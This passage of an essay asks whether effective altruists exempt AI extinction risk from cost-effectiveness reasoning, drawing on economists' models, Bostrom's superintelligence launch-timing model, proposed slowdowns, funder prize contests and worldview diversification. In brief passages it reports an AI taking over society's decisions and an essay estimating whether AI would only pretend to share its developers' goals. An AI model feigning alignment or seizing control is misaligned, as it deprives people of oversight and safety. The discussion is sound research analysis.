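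That affects the recommended shares, but not the calculation that turns $10 million per life into $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death. By the same calculation, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $330 billion to the country. If effective altruists are right that basis points are available for millions or even a few billion dollars, the government should buy them. The baseline case assumes that they are far more expensive.

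Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* and praises its simple, transparent analysis. But he questions its assumption that a country can choose its spending on AI safety separately from how fast it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He also doubts the surveys of AI researchers that suggest a high risk, because people handle small probabilities badly and the wording of a question can sway their answers. For comparison, he notes that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting climate change, a danger whose probabilities are better understood.

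The exchange between Jones and Lashkari shows that a standard economic method can assign human survival a finite value, and can sometimes imply that nothing should be spent to protect it. Neither was speaking for effective altruism, so the exchange doesn't show what effective altruists would accept.

### Whether a price constrains anyone

The exemption hypothesis predicted that effective altruists would refuse to name a price or would take offence at being asked. Several readily named one, and some set a maximum they would pay. Linch revisited the $100 million figure in 2022, calling it off-the-cuff, saying there were more reasons to raise it than to lower it, and worrying that others would rely on it too much. People do not usually talk this way about the price of something they hold sacred.

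Still, the prices range from $5.4 million to $70 billion, a factor of about 13,000. Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. NunoSempere's $70 billion, for example, was an estimate of value, while his $5.4 million was a bargain price. But the estimated cost of AI safety work alone varies by a factor of about 700. By comparison, uncertainty about the death rate in Chad changes GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine there by a factor of less than six, and better data would narrow that range.

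There is also little sign that funders have used prices per basis point to decide many grants. According to NunoSempere, they more often rely on expert intuition and an implicit funding bar. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI, tends to spend about an hour on each grant. NunoSempere published the thresholds years after writing them, and says that the quirks of funding institutions would now make such work seem hardly worth the effort.

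If a funder adopts Linch's $100 million bar, a $10 million project has to lower existential risk by a tenth of a basis point, or one chance in 100,000. At Cotra's figure of $20 billion, one chance in 20 million would be enough. Nobody can measure which of these a research group achieves, so a grantmaker can usually find a defensible estimate to justify funding a project they already like or rejecting one they dislike. This is true whether the grantmaker is open-minded or would never move the money to bednets.

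## Accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI

Someone who holds human survival sacred can still pay a stated price to reduce existential risk, because the money makes survival more likely. It is harder for that person to accept extra danger to everyone in return for other benefits, such as longer lives, faster economic growth or earlier cures, because that means choosing to do something that might end humanity.

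The kind of benefit also matters. If AI could cure ageing, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths, so the choice would be a tragic trade-off. Risking extinction for higher incomes is much closer to a taboo trade-off, so willingness to accept that risk is better evidence that AI risk is not exempt from cost-effectiveness reasoning.

### Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent

The most detailed calculation comes from Nick Bostrom, whose "Astronomical Waste" had put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to heart surgery and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every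 day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

The paper takes a person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that new medicine kept everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years or so (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

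(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 0.97.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, the highest tolerable risk is 44 per cent, even with the prospect of 1,400 years.

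In a reply to a reader, Bostrom warned against concluding that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable. The inequality shows only when life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out how the gains are distributed and how people feel about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom allows for this in later models, using a mildly curved function from health economics that values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. But that change alone would lower the threshold only to 93 per cent.

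### When to launch

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people who might have benefited keep dying. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

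(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table applies this formula, without any discounting, to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
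| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

A short wait is enough if safety research advances quickly, but if it hardly advances, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extremely high. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven years, because people then care less about the centuries they stand to gain. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, the same discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner.

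The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With that lower rate, the formula puts the launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19, after a wait of almost 20 years instead of nine. The true answer lies between these two results, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages.

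Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, since they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow down. In most of his scenarios it is therefore best to pause for months or a few years once developers have such a system, before full deployment, and in many it is also best to speed up the system's development. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also run safety tests, he thinks they should launch early when the tests go well and keep working when they go badly, rather than fix a date in advance.

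His answer depends on the facts. If people became confident that medicine without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to survive that long. Someone who had already decided to favour speed or safety would have no reason to change their answer because of a medical forecast.

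But Bostrom has not said that he would accept the gamble himself. The paper leaves out future generations, digital minds and several stranger possibilities, such as that we live in a computer simulation. It lists many ways a pause could backfire, for instance by pushing research into military programmes or becoming permanent, but endorses no policy. He told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, though it might be one part of a reasonable outlook. The paper is good evidence that Bostrom, who proposed Maxipok, is willing to calculate how much extinction risk longer lives are worth, but weaker evidence of what he would choose.

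Including future generations changes the result far more than discounting does. Suppose nearly all value lies in the distant future, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year. The main drawback of delay is longer exposure to those other dangers. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch AI is after 38 years, when the risk has dropped to about 0.9 per cent. A longtermist who reasons this way also accepts some risk of extinction, but only to avoid other risks of extinction, and someone who held human survival sacred could do the same.

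### Why economists reach opposite answers

Chad Jones, the economist who calculated how much of national income to spend on AI safety, had earlier asked how much danger faster growth would justify. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but might kill everyone. In a simple example from the draft version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year the AI runs raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

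Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because additional consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying. Jones shows that society should run the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10 ÷ 1 = 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the ratio reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, during which humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. Society should switch the AI off at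 that point, after four and a half years and a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target ratio is 5, and people today already value life more highly than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a much more cautious conclusion. It compares growth of 1.75 per cent a year without advanced AI to much faster growth after an AI takes over society's main decisions, a takeover that might kill everyone immediately. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for growth of 30 per cent a year, with the future discounted at 3 per cent. The last column repeats the calculation using Jones's assumption that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption.

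| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So risk aversion explains only part of the caution. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at a minimal level of consumption is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. If risk aversion is 1.5, wellbeing is already at 99.5 per cent of its upper limit, so even limitless wealth could hardly improve it. On Jones's assumption it is at only 75 per cent, which leaves far more to gain. Whether to go ahead with AI can therefore depend on a technical choice about how bad extreme poverty is, which few people arguing over AI have considered.

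Longer lives make a high risk easier to justify, because years of life gained are directly comparable with years lost to extinction and do not lose their value as people grow richer. Jones finds that if AI also lowers mortality, large risks can be worth taking even when risk aversion is high. This explains most of the difference between Bostrom, who starts from longer lives, and Growiec and Prettner, who count only consumption. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that extinction may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. When individuals die, others can still have children, so evolution may have made people more averse to dangers that threaten everyone at once.

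None of these economists was speaking for effective altruism, but Houlden (2024) wrote a response to Jones for its members. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains Jones's argument and adds the option of pausing for six months to make AI safer. The pause lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, but it also postpones rapid growth. In most cases Houlden tried, the pause did more harm than good. It helped only when risk aversion was low and either society cared a great deal about the future or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk.

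Houlden warned readers not to take these figures literally, but he still told effective altruists that half a year of safety work might not be worth the economic growth lost to it. This comes closer to a taboo trade-off than anything in Bostrom's paper, because the benefit is money rather than lives.

### Objections and condemnation

Bostrom's paper provoked a long argument online, much of it about his premises. One critic pointed out that a count of life-years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, the survival of the world and the ability to understand it. Bostrom answered that many people also want their parents to live longer, which is a reason to hurry. His reply is fair about families but does not address the wish for humanity to continue.

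Another critic drew on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies would be no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The survivors of the massacre could at least have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble. The critic concluded that the gamble must be worse than the massacre, which the critic considered plainly horrible.

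Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are identical, and that the massacre would treat people very unequally. The inequality is a real difference between the two cases, but his first point is weaker, because a developer who launches a system that will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

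Other readers worried that a few powerful people might make superintelligence obey only them, leaving everyone else in permanent servitude. The models leave out this outcome, which could be worse than death. One reader asked why Bostrom had treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

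In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) raises similar objections and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He sees it in both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what people actually want, and never mentions consent. Most of humanity would have no say in the launch of superintelligence, unlike a patient deciding whether to have surgery. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

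Häggström also predicts that an ordinary person would swear at the questioner, rather than name a percentage, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. That reaction would resemble people's outrage at taboo trade-offs. Some of Bostrom's other readers came close to such outrage themselves, and one compared Bostrom's approach to advising a person who is indifferent to killing others to stay alive.

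But condemnation alone does not show that these critics hold human survival sacred. People condemn drunk drivers but accept the ordinary dangers of traffic, because drunk drivers impose a needless risk on others who never agreed to it. Häggström similarly objects to the lack of consent, which a vote could in principle remedy. A 97 per cent risk should also appal anyone who places a large but finite value on future generations. Testing whether the critics would refuse every trade would require asking them about a risk of one in a million and much greater benefits.

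Some people who condemned the trade still examined it, whereas Tetlock's participants had often dismissed an offensive idea without examining it. The critic who came up with the comparison to a massacre had also programmed Bostrom's timing model and reported a small error in one of its tables.

Häggström's fear of what policymakers might do with the paper is better evidence of a taboo, because he objects to circulating the calculation as well as to its premises. But he has a practical reason for this fear, since he thinks Amodei already wants to press ahead and might be encouraged by Bostrom's conclusions. These replies are also weak evidence about effective altruists in general, because some of the critics may not belong to the movement and people with strong feelings are the most likely to comment.

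### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seem to refuse the trade altogether. As Bostrom describes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. The treaty establishing the ban would have no end date.

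However, they also believe that superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone. At a risk of 99 per cent, launching it would give people now alive an expected

0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years,

which is much less than the 40 they already have. Anyone who shares this estimate should therefore oppose the launch even by Bostrom's simplest calculation, without placing any special value on survival. At 95 per cent the same sum gives 70 years and favours launching, but a 3 per cent discount rate would reverse that. A ban at such high levels of risk is what we would expect both from people who calculate and from people who would never consider the trade.

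Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of researchers genetically engineered for extraordinary intelligence. If so, they would accept some risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI, though how low the risk would have to be is unclear. They object to today's level of risk, and they disagree with Bostrom mainly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer.

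People who would ban AI indefinitely at a much lower risk are harder to explain. Bostrom mentions the argument that nobody should expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. Someone who values future generations has good reason to refuse those odds today. But if safety research kept cutting the risk by a tenth each year, the longtermist in the earlier example would wait about 22 years and then go ahead. A person who would keep the ban however safe AI became, and whatever it offered, would be treating survival as sacred in the full sense, but refusing a one-in-ten risk today does not commit anyone to that position.

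### What a delay is worth

By late 2026 the argument had moved from whether to build superintelligence to how much to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He still called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of it. Bostrom's timing model also assumes that the odds can be changed.

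Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

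The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by estimating how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and estimated that even a 60-day wait before each new model could be used for research would delay superintelligence by only about four months, since researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

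Whether such delays are worthwhile also depends on how many people would die during them. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of these people. The table shows the number of deaths for each delay, at 170,000 a day, and how much the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to save as many of the eight billion people now alive.

| Measure | Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in risk needed |
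|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training postponement | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day wait before research use | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait before research use | 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 points |
| One year's delay | 365 days | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| Ten years' delay | 3,650 days | 620 million | 7.8 points |

These figures overstate the harm of waiting, because new treatments would take years to reach everyone and no medicine prevents every death. They also leave out future generations, and counting them would make a delay easier to justify. But the figures let supporters and opponents of a slowdown disagree about something specific. Someone who believes 60-day waits would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point should favour them even if only people alive today count.

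Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown should last. In September Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He would therefore accept some risk from AI to avoid what he considers a worse one, rather than to gain some ordinary benefit.

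If the promised cures are real, many people alive today could still die waiting for them under Lifland's preferred policy. By the calculation in the table, a ten-year slowdown would have to reduce the chance of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to make up for the lives that might be lost. Someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent could reasonably expect a decade of research to achieve this. If the chance is only 5 per cent, it can't fall by eight points, so the case for waiting that long would have to depend on the benefit to future generations.

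## How effective altruist funders test and separate their AI spending

What funders do with their money is better evidence than the figures they publish, because anyone can put a price on extinction without acting on it. Two of the movement's largest funders have offered to pay people to argue that AI risk is small, which they would have little reason to do if they had exempted it from comparison with other causes.

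### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on hard judgements that too few outsiders had examined. He thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". He wanted to know soon if it was, because the answer would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

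The questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Beckstead meant roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace people in any job. The fund published its own estimates and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of those estimates to a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Thresholds for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% |
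| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, even if no estimate crossed a threshold. Beckstead recognized that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to let an independent panel of superforecasters recommend prizes that the fund had failed to award. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

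FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Nobody found out whether a winning essay would have changed the fund's grants.

Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest, offering $225,000 for six essays on two of the same questions: whether AGI would arrive by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it arrived by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

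Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less about AI. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an analogy with human evolution that some people use to predict AI suddenly outgrowing its developers' control. David Wheaton estimated a chance of under 1 per cent that AI would by default only pretend to share its developers' goals. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

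Schukraft warned that the judges had sometimes rewarded these essays for arguing clearly, even when they rejected the conclusion. An organizer later told readers that the winners had not changed the judges' views very much. The judges' initial estimates of the chance of catastrophe given AGI had ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent. One reader was upset that the list of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried just when the reader thought the danger had become urgent, and wanted it to publish its current estimate alongside the list. This faintly resembles the offence that forbidden base rates cause, but the reader objected to a misleading impression and did not ask Open Philanthropy to withhold the prizes.

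### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not previously funded the tournament, but it had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes, explained their reasoning, and then tried to persuade one another. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

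The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For catastrophes in general, including extinction, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the superforecasters gave only a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction. The Future Fund's estimates imply a much larger danger. Multiplying its 60 per cent chance of AGI this century by its 15 per cent chance of catastrophe gives

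0.60 × 0.15 = 9 per cent,

or about 24 times the superforecasters' figure. The comparison is rough, since the fund also counted catastrophes that leave people alive, and its 15 per cent applied only to AGI that arrives by 2070.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. The format may be part of the reason. Participants complained that they were debating strangers through slow written comments in large teams, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher estimates may partly reflect the movement's own views.

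The superforecasters in the stalemate had no career or community that depended on AI being harmless, yet they were as hard to persuade as the experts. Effective altruists who keep their estimates after hearing a good counterargument are behaving like the other participants, so their stubbornness doesn't show that they hold anything sacred.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that AI advanced faster than either group expected, and that the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per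 cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

The superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, but the other results do not suggest that they were also wrong about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly.

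### What the contests changed

Neither contest seems to have led anyone to spend less on AI. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier to run, so the field was now short of money and people rather than promising lines of research.

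Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, had spent most of his time there on global health. At first he doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and every year he half expected AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and he now regards rapid progress as the default. He cites a finding that experts predicted the pace of AI better than superforecasters did, but also says that extrapolating from recent trends is how bubbles form.

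Berger changed his mind because of evidence, as the protection hypothesis predicts. But he moved towards the cause, and a community that held the cause sacred would welcome that too. A better test would be whether a funder cuts its AI budget when the evidence favours spending less. So far the evidence about the speed of AI has mostly favoured spending more, so funders have had few chances to show that they would make such a cut.

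The contests' questions also covered only probabilities and dates. An entrant who accepted the 15 per cent but argued that bednets were still a better use of money could not have won one of the large prizes for changing an estimate. Neither could an entrant who argued, as Maxipok's critics do, that survival is only one of the things that matter for the future.

Even a winning essay might have left AI safety ranked above other causes. Suppose safety work lowers existential risk by one basis point for $100 million, the price Linch would gladly pay. It would then be about 32 times as cost-effective as bednets at saving people alive today. If the benefit of the work shrinks in proportion to the risk, lowering the Future Fund's estimate from 15 to 7 per cent would reduce that multiple to about 15. Lowering it to 3 per cent, which would have won the top prize, would reduce the multiple to about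 six. Only an estimate as low as the superforecasters', 24 times smaller than the Future Fund's, would make AI safety roughly as cost-effective as bednets, and a longtermist would need an even lower estimate to consider the two equal.

The Future Fund was therefore offering $1.5 million for arguments that might have changed how much it spent on AI, or on which projects, without changing AI's rank among its causes. Still, a community seems unlikely to pay that much for attacks on something it holds sacred. But people can revise a probability and still refuse to reconsider what follows from it, like the students who accepted the insurer's figures but objected to using them.

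### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving also has a policy that keeps bednets and AI safety from competing directly for most of its money. Under worldview diversification, a funder divides its money among moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the one with the highest calculated return. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four outlooks that currently guide its grants, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Once each outlook has its share, a malaria programme competes with other health programmes, and an AI project competes with other ways of preventing catastrophes.

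Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, gave the original reasons for the policy. He began with the case against it. At the time, a dollar spent on corporate campaigns could spare about 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 per cent better, a dollar buys

200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years,

or one for each cent. Saving a year of human life from malaria cost about $100. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bednets, and someone who thinks hens do not suffer should think them worthless. It would be a strange coincidence if the true ratio made the two about equal. A donor who wants to do the most good, and does not mind failing, seems to have reason to pick the best bet and put everything on it.

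Karnofsky's first answer was that returns diminish. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to spend and ten outlooks to choose from. One sum does 5 units of good under the best outlook and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting everything into the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while spreading the money achieves

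5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units.

This argument fails if the best outlook is sufficiently better than the rest. If one sum did 100 units of good under the best outlook, concentrating would achieve 200 units and spreading only 109. With these numbers, concentrating does more good when the best outlook is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument works only for outlooks of roughly similar value, and longtermist calculations usually show a much larger advantage for work on existential risk.

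He also argued from fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever got the money would support everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would give up about half of what the money could have done for her own cause, and the others would gain far more. This argument treats the outlooks as though they belonged to different people, so none is entitled to override the rest just because it implies higher stakes.

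Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on a bolder claim, that the outlooks share no obvious scale. It rejects even the value of saving a human life as a common unit, because people with different outlooks disagree about which kinds of things matter as well as how much. It concedes that this view is controversial and that the policy will fail to maximize the good by any single standard.

Coefficient Giving's refusal to use a common scale covers hens, bednets and scientific research as well as AI. People protecting a sacred value would be expected to refuse such a scale too, but the exemption hypothesis says that effective altruists made an exception for existential risk alone. Coefficient Giving also gives reasons for the policy and says that it might change course if one outlook came to look overwhelmingly better. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, it finds the comparison too difficult rather than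 offensive.

The policy may even protect funding for bednets from being moved to AI safety. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy could either divide its money according to how plausible it found each outlook, or multiply everything out on a common scale and give all the money to the outlook with the most at stake. She thought most reasonable versions of the second method would choose longtermism. People who held AI risk sacred would have no reason to prefer the first method, because AI risk would win the comparison that method avoids.

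Karnofsky seems to have wanted protection against that kind of certainty. He mentioned people who favour the far future even if there is a 99 per cent chance that the arguments for it are misguided, because so much is at stake if the arguments are right. He thought they were "leaving open no realistic possibility of changing their minds". *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes a similar point from Berger, who said that the internal logic of some causes can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder may want to step back before committing fully to one.

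*Statistical foundations* also shows how hard it is to justify the policy with ordinary expected value. If returns do not diminish, a donor who maximizes expected value should fund only the cause with the best estimate, however uncertain that estimate is. Dividing the money makes sense for a donor who wants to limit the worst possible mistake. Suppose that neither AI safety nor bednets does harm, and that the most AI safety could achieve per dollar is nine times the most bednets could. This donor would give AI safety 90 per cent of the money and bednets 10 per cent. But somebody has to choose the number nine, and no evidence determines it.

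A commenter objected that such caution serves the donor better than the people she helps. A donor might have to choose between a 60 per cent chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by coin toss. If she is cautious, she may prefer the certainty, though each of the two would rather have a 60 per cent chance of help than a 50 per cent one. The post's author replied that refusing all caution is also a problem, because it leads to absurd gambles, and doubted that people who diversify care much about having a flawless defence.

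Another objection matters more for AI. Preventing an AI catastrophe would save people alive today, as bednets do. A funder can therefore compare the two without settling whether future people or hens count, and someone who cares only about living people should want to know which saves them more cheaply. Coefficient Giving could correctly reply that its outlooks also differ over what counts as good evidence. But this means its AI programme never has to meet the standard of proof used in its health programme, even where both aim to save the same people.

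### Standards of evidence for health and AI

Researchers can check the main figures in GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine in Chad, but NunoSempere says a randomized trial of reducing existential risk is impossible because it would require several copies of the world. Funders could instead test intermediate results, for example by comparing people a fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected, but few organizations in the field have tried such tests. An analyst can also estimate a project's chance of success at each step, though NunoSempere warns that someone who pushes this method far enough may end up distrusting the answer.

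In practice, grantmakers mostly fall back on expert intuition, and the Long-Term Future Fund's average of about an hour per grant is an extreme case. The contrast with GiveWell is less stark once we allow for the sums involved. The fund's grants usually range from $5,000 to $200,000, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. If it spends an hour on a $50,000 grant, the same effort per dollar would allow

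$10,400,000 ÷ $50,000 = 208 hours

for GiveWell's grant in Chad, or about five weeks of one person's time. A small funder can reasonably spend little time on a small grant. More time would also help less, since there is little data to examine.

AI funders' evidence is mostly about people and organizations. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. These figures show that the programme produced researchers, but they don't measure how much those researchers have reduced AI risk, and GiveWell would not recommend a malaria charity on comparable evidence.

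In 2021, when Berger ran Open Philanthropy's work on global health, he considered the lack of feedback on longtermist projects a serious weakness. In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, he said that funding for cage-free campaigns had grown more than tenfold because funders could see that the campaigns were winning. Trials had also shown that a new generation of bednets worked 20 per cent better than the old. Longtermist projects might run for years without such results, and Berger suspected that this reduced their value by more than people assumed. He added that the longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. If the team had felt it owed a sacred cause all it could give, it would probably have found something to fund.

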